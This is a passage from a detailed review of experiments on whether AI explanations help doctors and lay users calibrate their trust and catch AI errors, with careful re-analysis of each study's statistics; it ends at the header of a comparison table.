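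None of these results directly tests the asymmetry. If odd explanations have a significant effect and familiar ones don't, the two effects may still be the same size. A proper test would check whether trust without an explanation is closer to trust with a familiar one than to trust with an odd one:

asymmetry = trust with none − (trust with familiar + trust with odd) / 2

If a familiar explanation raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations and an odd one lowers it by 0.8, average trust across the two groups is 0.3 standard deviations lower than with no explanation. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 130 people per group, or 390 in total. The cats-and-dogs study had 20 per group. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that odd explanations lower trust more than familiar ones raise it is a plausible hypothesis about highlights and similar displays, with weaker support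 for written reasons.

### Accurate answers for strange reasons

If the asymmetry holds, honest explanations could make an accurate AI less useful. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, users follow 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so their final answers are right 85% of the time. Now suppose the AI gives its real reasons, which look strange, and users follow both its correct and wrong answers 15 percentage points less often. Their discrimination, the gap between those two rates, is still 30 points, but their accuracy falls to 73%.

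Developers could avoid this loss by showing no explanation, or by replacing the real reasons with familiar ones that don't describe how the AI works. If the familiar reasons only restore the original following rates, accuracy returns to 85% and users are no better at spotting errors than they were without an explanation. A developer who compared only the two kinds of explanation would find accuracy 12 points higher with the familiar reasons and might conclude that they had improved people's judgment.

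Showing users the AI's track record is a more honest way to keep their trust, since accuracy had the larger influence on trust in the study by Papenmeier and colleagues. But a good record can rest on a cue that works only in the test data, like the objects that appeared only in the benign images in the study by Boggust and colleagues. To find out whether it does, someone has to test the AI on images that lack the suspected cue or show it beside melanomas.

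## Studies of doctors given explanations in their own terms

The experiments with boxes and highlighted words mostly tested lay people, who, unlike doctors, had no professional reasons of their own to compare with the AI's. Chanda and colleagues built their melanoma system to cite the same signs as dermatologists, then measured whether these explanations changed how clinicians trusted and used it.

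### The melanoma reader study

The study ran from July to December 2022. Its 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse who specialised in skin cancer screening. Each diagnosed 15 images three times: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the AI's diagnosis and its reasons. The images showed seven melanomas and seven nevi (moles), and one image appeared twice.

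For each sign it cited, the system showed whether it had found strong evidence or only some. In both AI phases, the clinicians knew how often the system was right about melanomas and about moles. They rated their trust in each AI diagnosis from 1 to 10. In all three phases, they also rated their confidence in their own diagnoses.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
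| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Seeing its reasons as well added 0.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). With the reasons, 52 clinicians became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same.

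The average ratings in the paper imply that when the clinicians saw reasons, their trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and their confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The paper reports larger increases of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, both statistically significant. These figures seem to be averages of the percentage change on each image, a method that exaggerates increases. For example, if a doctor's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although her average trust hasn't changed.

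The clinicians' trust didn't become noticeably better calibrated either. Trust averaged 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it didn't. The researchers had adjusted the system's certainty scores to reflect how often it was right, so a clinician with calibrated trust should have trusted it less when it was uncertain. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly lower in the uncertain cases (7.69 against 7.82).

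We can also estimate how often they followed correct diagnoses. If the AI was right on 81% of the images, as it was on its test set, then:

overall agreement = 0.81 × (agreement when right) + 0.19 × (agreement when wrong)

Solving this gives agreement with correct diagnoses of about 80% without reasons and 82% with them. The gap between agreement with correct and wrong diagnoses therefore shrank from about 17 points to about 14. This is no evidence that the reasons helped clinicians spot errors, and only weak evidence that they made matters worse. Each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with wrong diagnoses ran from −1.2 to +10.9 points, so the reasons might have had no effect on over-reliance or might have increased it substantially.

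### Did shared reasons go with more trust?

When clinicians and the AI had made the same diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more if its reasons overlapped more with their own (correlation 0.087). The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for moles, so clinicians trusted the AI slightly less on moles when its reasons were more like theirs.

These relationships are weak: squaring the correlations shows that overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust (measured by rank) overall and about 5% for melanomas. One reason may be that the AI and the clinician often gave different reasons. The median overlap across all images was close to zero, so in about half of the cases the two lists had almost nothing in common.

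The paper also reports 366 shared melanoma diagnoses in one place and 567 in another. Only 366 fits the stated total of 871, which includes 505 shared mole diagnoses. The discrepancy is probably a reporting error, and a correlation of 0.23 would be clearly distinguishable from zero with either count.

A bigger concern is that clear-cut lesions may have produced both the high trust and the similar lists. The correlation of −0.05 with trust ratings from the second phase counts against this, but Chanda and colleagues report it only for melanomas and moles combined. In the third phase, a positive correlation for melanomas and a negative one for moles largely cancelled out, and the same could have happened in the second. The second-phase result therefore supports the overall correlation of 0.087 better than the 0.23 for melanomas.

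The researchers attribute the result for moles to one of the AI's reasons, "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen it for most of the moles, so it became the AI's most common reason for diagnosing a mole. Many participants disagreed with it. The researchers suggest that this reason put clinicians off because a human wouldn't have made that mistake, citing a finding by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that people regard a machine as more accurate when it makes mistakes like their own.

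This could explain why there was no positive correlation for moles, but it doesn't explain a negative one. Perhaps the clinicians who shared this reason had themselves found the mole deceptive, and so were wary of any diagnosis of it, including one they agreed with.

### Other explanations for the rise in trust

Every clinician saw the plain AI before the version that gave reasons, and no group used the plain AI twice. Some of the rise in trust and confidence may therefore have come from getting used to the system, or from judging the same images for a third time. If half the clinicians had seen the reasons first, the researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the reasons.

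The third phase also added named signs, outlines, statements of certainty and a tutorial video all at once. More importantly, the study compared familiar reasons with no reasons, rather than with unfamiliar ones, so any explanation might have raised trust by a similar amount. The only evidence about familiarity itself is the correlation with overlap, and the researchers observed that overlap but did not vary it.

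Researchers could run the missing experiment in dermatology. Chanda and colleagues note that dermatologists describe magnified lesions in two vocabularies, one metaphorical and one descriptive, and that a system using one could alienate doctors who use the other. Researchers could give every doctor the same diagnosis and signs, but randomly assign whether the wording matches the doctor's training. This would vary how familiar the wording is while keeping the medical content the same, but it would not test the effect of familiar reasoning.

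In this study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified lesions gained slightly more accuracy from the reasons (a correlation of 0.2), as one would expect if reasons help people who can check them. Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate when the AI gave no reasons, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw reasons. But a group that scores unusually well by chance in one phase tends to score worse in the next, so the reasons may not have caused that decline.

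### The argument for accepting familiar explanations

Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are more likely to use a system they trust. This is reasonable when the system is more accurate than the doctors. The clinicians scored 66.2% alone and the AI scored about 81%, so a dermatologist who ignored it would lose a useful second opinion. But the argument supports anything that makes doctors rely on the AI more often, including an explanation that makes them follow it indiscriminately. Their argument that doctors can verify familiar reasons does bear on calibration, but the reader study didn't find a clear calibration benefit.

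They concede that a system steered towards familiar signs may miss patterns humans don't see, but their tests showed no sign that this reduced accuracy. The same type of network scored 80% when they trained it without the dermatologists' reasons, and two leading alternative methods scored 79% and 81.5%. However, the melanoma system learned from only 2,646 images. With a much larger dataset, an unrestricted model might find useful patterns that doctors have missed, and restricting it could then reduce accuracy more.

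### A later study finds a gain in accuracy

Many of the same researchers ran the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with help from an AI that gave no reasons, then again at least two weeks later with the AI's reasons included. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Since each image was worth 6.25 points, the 2.8-point gain is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Individual results again varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

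The study had two parts. In one, researchers tracked the eyes of 51 dermatologists by webcam, and these dermatologists gained 3.2 points. In the other, 25 dermatologists wore a dedicated eye-tracking device and gained 2.3 points. The second gain was not statistically significant, but a real effect of this size could easily go undetected in a group that small.

The researchers suggest several reasons why they found a significant gain this time. The new AI was more accurate (86.5% versus 81%). It showed only the reason it was most confident in, while the earlier system listed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also had less to do because they didn't have to rate their trust and confidence.

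These differences may have helped, but chance alone could explain why the two results differ. Calculated from the reported P values, the 95% intervals are roughly −1.0 to 2.8 points for the earlier study and 0.6 to 5.0 for the later one, so they overlap considerably. The gap between the two estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a gain of about 1.7 points, which is a better summary than saying that one study found an effect and the other found none.

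Even this figure may overstate how much the reasons contributed. Both studies used the same fixed order, so practice with the AI could have produced part of the gain. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they see, but people can get better at using an AI without remembering particular images. Some clinicians are credited in both studies, so the two are not fully independent. The later study found no correlation between the benefit and years of experience, which makes the earlier finding about experience less convincing, though the two studies defined experience differently.

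The 2024 version based its diagnosis on the signs it had detected. The new version has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, which allowed the researchers to train it on images that no dermatologist had annotated. This improved its accuracy, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the stated signs. The new network can output "melanoma" without having detected grey patterns, even if it then lists grey patterns as a reason. The doctors' improvement doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because a clue about where to look could help a doctor whether or not the AI had used it.

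The eye-tracking data give little sign that the reasons prompted doctors to inspect the AI's mistakes more closely. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases. When doctors agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped more often per image with reasons than without (16.7 times against 14.2), but they also had more to read. Eye tracking cannot distinguish checking a reason from just reading it.

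### When accurate reasons support a wrong diagnosis

A doctor who checks the AI's reasons faces a harder problem when those reasons are true but the diagnosis is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and participants marked it as definitely present, maybe present or not present.

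Participants saw 20 images under each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers randomised the order and told participants that each condition used a different AI, although all four used the same classifier. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they described evidence much as a colleague would.

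Three radiologists rated the clinical accuracy of each explanation on a seven-point scale. This is not the same as measuring whether it matched a participant's own reasons. But accurate reasons will usually survive a check against the image, which makes the ratings useful for testing whether such a check protects people. The researchers divided the explanations into a more accurate and a less accurate half, which gives four kinds of case:

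| | AI's finding is right | AI's finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **More accurate reasons** | Convincing: correctly suggests pneumonia and describes the evidence well | Misleading: wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs but gives highly rated reasons |
| **Less accurate reasons** | Confusing: correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled foreign material but explains it badly | Revealing: wrongly suggests a collapsed area of lung and gives poor reasons |

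Averaged over all cases, accuracy was similar across the four conditions, but it differed when the researchers separated correct from incorrect advice. When the AI was wrong, participants given written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. When the written reasons for a wrong finding were relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation.

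When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with written explanations than with saliency maps, because they accepted the AI's finding despite the poor reasons. Across all cases, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Together, these results suggest that written explanations made people agree more often without paying enough attention to the quality of the explanations.

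Saliency maps seem to have made people more discerning. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, as in the convincing and revealing cases, a map combined with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation and by 7.1 points compared with text alone. In the misleading and confusing cases, saliency maps alone reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

Participants didn't recognise which format served them best. They ranked written explanations highest and saliency maps lowest. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the versions were equally accurate.

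Kayser and colleagues did not randomly assign accurate or inaccurate reasons to the same X-ray. A wrong finding with good reasons may therefore belong to a harder image, which a doctor would have misread anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for each image's difficulty and by comparing the explanations with the no-explanation condition on similar images. They also chose cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented, so the experiment doesn't measure how often misleading cases would occur in a hospital. It does show that checking true statements about an X-ray may not be enough to catch a wrong diagnosis.

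### Changing the reasons while keeping the advice

Researchers can study familiar explanations more directly by giving doctors the same advice with reasons that do or don't make clinical sense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors that raised or lowered each dose. A panel of three specialists identified explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge, and the engineers added mathematical constraints to prevent them. With the constraints, the AI's top ten factors included 80.6% of those the specialists had chosen, up from 58.6%.

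Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with specialists' doses. The average error fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 when the clinicians also saw the reasons. The last drop was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose significantly, from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

In ten cases, the researchers replaced the sensible reasons with nonsensical ones by shuffling the factors and their effects. The recommended doses still came from the same AI. The clinicians benefited less, and some did worse than they had without the explanations. Junior clinicians were the most vulnerable. This suggests that the content of an explanation matters to doctors, not just its presence. But the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so we can't tell how much of the harm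 came from worse dosing. The study was also too small to be more than suggestive. Because it didn't pair sensible reasons with deliberately bad doses, it can't show whether sensible reasons help clinicians reject a bad dose or make them more likely to accept it.

The researchers obtained the match by adding a constraint to the method that produces explanations, leaving the dosing model unchanged. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to recommend less insulin, which makes no medical sense. With the constraint, the explanation counted it as a reason to recommend more. If the original explanation was inaccurate, the constraint corrected it. But if the model really did respond to rising blood sugar in the wrong way, the new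 explanation would hide a dangerous fault by giving doctors a reason they find sensible.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) may show how clinicians respond when an AI's reasons don't match their own. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The AI explained its estimates by showing similar parts of images from its training data. These explanations did not significantly change the clinicians' trust or reliance, though trust ratings fell slightly. The researchers suggest that some clinicians trusted the AI less because its method differed from how they estimate age by eye.

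The researchers made that suggestion after seeing the results, and ten participants were too few to test it properly. The average also hid large differences between clinicians. One clinician agreed with the AI 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so this group, at least, seemed to have some idea of whether the explanations were helping them.

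Clinicians appear to use a match with their own experience as a test of quality. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports that ten cardiovascular staff commented favourably in interviews on how well an AI's list of factors fitted their clinical experience. One doctor said of a blood marker that the AI had ranked most important, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The doctor would have approved just as strongly if the AI had then made a wrong prediction for that patient.

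### How much do explanations add to a prediction?

Several studies have measured doctors' performance without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. The table also includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes this experiment in its review of the field.

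| Task | Type of explanation | No AI | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, accuracy | Dermatologists' signs | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans, accuracy | Saliency maps | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin doses, average error | Factors approved by specialists | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Fetal age, average error | Similar earlier images | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

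In all four studies, doctors did slightly better with explanations than with the prediction alone, but none of the improvements was significant. There may be a small benefit that each study was too small to detect. But all four tested explanations last, so practice could have produced the same pattern. There is also no sign that explanations in the dermatologists' own terms worked better than ordinary saliency maps. Explanations in their own terms added 0.9 points to the dermatologists' accuracy on skin lesions, and saliency maps added 0.8 points to the neurosurgeons' accuracy. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a large advantage for familiar reasons would have been easier to see.

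Larger studies also have mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

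Expertise may partly protect people from trusting AI too much. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis, which tested several kinds of explanation, including some written by language models. Lay people deferred to the AI more when shown these explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its incorrect advice. This fits the idea that people need their own knowledge to check an explanation, though physicians may also resist wrong advice because they are more likely to know the right answer already.

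### Explanations and a biased model

Regulators have encouraged developers to provide explanations partly so that doctors can catch a model's errors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether explanations help in this way, using cases of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians diagnosed the cause correctly about 73% of the time on their own. When the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. When the predictions came with image-based explanations, it fell by 9.1 points instead.

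The difference between the two groups was not significant, and the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of protection. The explanations may have helped a little, but they didn't solve the problem. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

An explanation in familiar terms may not reveal a model's bias, even if it is easier to understand. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia too often in elderly patients because it has learned to associate age with the disease. A saliency map might highlight bones or other areas that seem irrelevant to pneumonia, which could make a doctor suspicious. An explanation limited to the accepted signs of pneumonia would leave out the patient's age and show the doctor only signs in the lungs, the kind of evidence she expected.

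## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

An explanation that shows a doctor only what she expected gives her no reason to look again. Psychologists call it expectation violation when someone notices that an output or explanation differs from what they expected. This can alert the person to an AI's mistake, and explanations might help by making mistakes more surprising. Most of the relevant experiments used everyday tasks and mainly lay participants.

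### Charts that should have exposed the error

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0 to 100%. About 40% of the participants had recruiting experience. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI's score. Three of the scores were accurate, meaning close to the average rating given beforehand by six psychology graduate students, and three were 40% too low.

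Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much five things, such as final grade and English, had counted for or against the applicant. When a score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars downwards as well. In one case, the chart showed that an above-average grade had counted strongly against an applicant, and that fluent English had also counted against them. Few recruiters would give such reasons, and anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong.

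After rating each applicant, participants reported how unexpected the AI's score was and how much they trusted the algorithm. The researchers measured reliance as the distance between the participant's rating and the AI's score, with a smaller distance meaning more reliance.

| | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
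| Distance from the AI's score | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

Participants found the low scores more surprising and trusted them less. The researchers tested whether surprise explained the loss of trust using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Surprise, measured as expectation violation, was 0.62 points lower for accurate scores, and each additional point was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.45, about the same as the total difference in trust of 0.44. Surprise accounted for less of the difference in behaviour, about 5.3 of the 12.3 points. Some of the rest may have nothing to do with noticing errors, because someone who ignored the AI would also end up further from a score that was too low.

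The mediation result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers randomized whether the scores were accurate, but not whether people were surprised. Participants also rated surprise and trust at the same time, so someone who disliked a score could have rated it unfavorably on both. The preregistered mediator was the AI's perceived competence, but the researchers replaced it with expectation violation while writing the paper because they decided it made more theoretical sense. They disclose the change, but it means the analysis did not test a prediction made in advance.

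The researchers expected the charts to make wrong scores more surprising, but found no sign that they did. Participants who saw charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5), yet they stayed closer to the scores that were too low than participants without charts did. For accurate scores, the charts made little difference. The charts therefore made participants worse at telling accurate scores from wrong ones.

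This effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Seeing charts accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the low scores, and less than 1% for the accurate scores. The interaction between charts and accuracy had a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of about 0.03, compared with about 0.53 for accuracy itself. The 0.53 is calculated from the reported test statistic; the paper prints 0.03, apparently by mistake.

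Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may have persuaded people more than its content. The negative bars might also have made people look for weaknesses in the CV. Either way, seeing reasons that few recruiters would accept did not alert participants to errors, which casts doubt on the idea that people will catch errors because the reasons look odd.

### Why similar cases worked better than feature weights

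In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used explanations. (A different group wrote *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*.) Half of the participants judged from census profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half judged from online biographies which of five professions a person had.

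Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 with help from an AI that was right on ten. For eight cases, they saw a feature-based explanation, which was a bar chart of weights for the profiles and coloured words for the biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

In the recordings, participants showed three kinds of intuition that could lead them to overrule the AI. The first was a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and said "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." The second was about features, for instance that age should count for more than education, and participants used these intuitions to find fault with the AI's reasons. The third was about the AI's limits. Participants became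 suspicious when it gave weight to a person's sex or had been wrong about similar cases.

Adding up the paper's counts for the two tasks gives the share of final answers that were right:

| | No AI | Feature weights | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 70.4% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| AI wrong | 44.2% | 20.5% | 43.6% |
| All cases | 60.6% | 62.5% | 71.2% |

Participants gave 114 right answers out of 130 when the AI was right, whether they saw feature weights or similar cases. When the AI was wrong, they gave 16 right answers out of 78 with feature weights and 34 out of 78 with similar cases. The AI was right 62.5% of the time, and participants were more accurate than that only when they saw similar cases. However, no one saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the feature weights may have caused the over-reliance or just failed to prevent it.

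Most of the advantage of similar cases seems to have come from showing people the AI's mistakes. For 23 of the 78 wrong predictions, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, which never happened with a right prediction. Participants reached the right answer on 20 of those 23 predictions. On the other 55, they were right 14 times (25%), hardly better than with feature weights. An earlier study by Wang and Yin found no benefit from examples, but Chen, Liao and colleagues point out that it used only examples the AI had got right.

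The AI was also less likely to be right when the feature weights for and against an answer nearly cancelled out, but people didn't use this warning sign. Such balanced explanations accompanied 41 of the 78 wrong predictions and only 23 of the 130 right ones. When the AI was wrong, participants did about equally badly whether the weights were balanced (9 right out of 41) or not (7 out of 37). A match or mismatch with people's own reasons could likewise be informative without anyone noticing.

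The formats also differed in how easily participants could use what they already knew. The highlighting format coloured words in the biography itself, and one participant said this led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. People who haven't read the case have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The format that showed similar cases left the biography unmarked, so participants could form a view first and then use ordinary knowledge to judge whether the new person resembled the examples.

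Few people have the knowledge to judge feature weights. Someone can be sure that occupation affects income without knowing how much weight it should get. In six instances, participants who saw feature weights gave up a right answer that the AI shared, mainly because they objected to some detail of the explanation. No one did this when the explanation showed similar cases instead.

There were also 18 cases in which participants who saw feature weights abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In eight of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, though some had considered only part of it. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. When the AI predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, one participant reconciled the two by deciding that the person could be a medical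 professor.

Participants' preferences didn't predict which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred feature weights and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights had done better with similar cases. The sample was small and unusual, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Chen, Liao and colleagues treat their statistics as exploratory, and the pooled figures here are exploratory too.

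### Wrong advice and wrong reasons

A real model produced both the answers and the explanations in that study, so bad answers and bad reasons were hard to separate. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) separated them with a bird identification task. The 136 participants, most with some knowledge of birds, each named the species in 12 photographs. They then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer.

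The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and in each set, three of the explanations were correct and three were incorrect. Some participants received written explanations, which counted as correct if they accurately described the species the AI had named. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's data, which counted as correct if all three showed that species. So the AI could correctly name a Nashville Warbler but support the answer with pictures of three other species, or it could name the wrong bird and show three pictures of the species it had named.

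An initial test divided participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. The clearest result came from experts who saw photographs. When they had named the bird correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect, but only 29% of the time if the explanation was correct.

Across all participants, correct explanations led people to accept more of the AI's corrections and also more of its mistakes. In signal detection terms, they lowered the threshold for following the AI. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on the accuracy of final answers, which is consistent with the gains and losses roughly cancelling out. Participants treated the quality of an explanation as evidence about the answer, even though the researchers had made correct explanations equally common for right and wrong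 advice. In practice, wrong answers may more often come with bad explanations, in which case this habit would be more useful.

Some of the "incorrect" explanations may have helped experts simply by showing the right bird. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee Warblers. The researchers classed the explanation as incorrect because it didn't fit the AI's answer. An expert who had recognised the bird would have seen three pictures supporting her own answer, which gave her good reason to keep it. This could account for part of the gap between 57% and 29%.

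Written explanations had no such effect on experts. An incorrect one might be that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head, and a false detail in a sentence is probably easier to miss than a picture of the wrong bird. Even non-experts could see when the three photographs didn't match each other. They accepted the AI's corrections 26 percentage points more often when the photographs were correct than when they were incorrect, but the difference for text was only three points. Non-experts got only 6% to 8% of the birds right without help, so the study provides little evidence about how well they stuck to right answers.

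Spitzer and colleagues varied whether the reasons were true of the species named. For an expert who knows what that species looks like, this is close to varying how familiar the reasons are, but they didn't ask participants what reasons they would have given. Their experts behaved like the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray study, who were more likely to accept a wrong finding when the written reasons for it were accurate.

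### What makes people switch

Two online experiments tested when people abandon their first answer. In Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues' *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw only an AI's answer, and the rest also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to it. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until it was right on only half the cars.

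Advice from such a poor AI led participants to switch from right answers to wrong ones more often (1.0 times each, on average) than from wrong answers to right ones (0.6 times). Seeing explanations was weakly correlated with switches to wrong answers (0.105) and hardly correlated with switches to right ones (0.039). With 200 participants, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

The paper concentrates on what lies behind these weak correlations. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency had opposing links to wrong switches:

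- **Direct link:** people who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong switches, once the analysis held their trust and sense of responsibility constant (−0.26).
- **Through trust:** they also thought the AI more competent, which went with more wrong switches (+0.21).
- **Through responsibility:** they held the AI more responsible for the result, which also went with more wrong switches (+0.22).

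The net association between perceived transparency and wrong switches was positive (0.17). This could explain why explanations help in some studies and hurt in others. But the study randomized only the explanations, and people may rate an AI as clear, competent and responsible because they like it. Explanations also raised perceived transparency only slightly (0.19), so their effect on wrong switches by this route is negligible (0.19 × 0.17 = 0.03).

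In the other experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, written text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and bar charts by about 4.9, though both estimates are very imprecise. Highlights had no significant effect, even though all three formats conveyed the same kind of information.

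Being more persuasive didn't make a format more helpful. The problem affected participants with AI experience who saw bar charts, as well as people new to AI who read text. The experienced group switched 53% of the time when the AI was right and 59% when it was wrong.

The researchers also found that many participants hadn't read the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the plainly incorrect answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and participants generally spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

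Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate.

### When explanations made no difference

Some experiments do not find that explanations increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as went into building it. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

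One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its answer on. The d′ values in this table were calculated from the reported rates.

| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
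| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

Participants told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and about equally well in all three groups. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether they were right or wrong. This is evidence that fluent written reasons don't always mislead people, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than those who saw none, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12 points even if all the decisions are treated as independent.

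The explanations replaced some of the reading without noticeably affecting the decisions. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence protected people from over-reliance, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group without access. Participants could also choose to do more research, which is easier than rejecting an answer, and a doctor who has to treat a patient today may not have that option.

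Explanations that point to evidence may help people judge claims better than explanations that only give reasons. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations for a chatbot's claims about data. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. Together, these results match the pattern of calibrated trust, but each experiment showed only half of it, and both measured ratings rather than behaviour.

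### Comparing the experiments

| Task | Users | What varied | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Was familiarity varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
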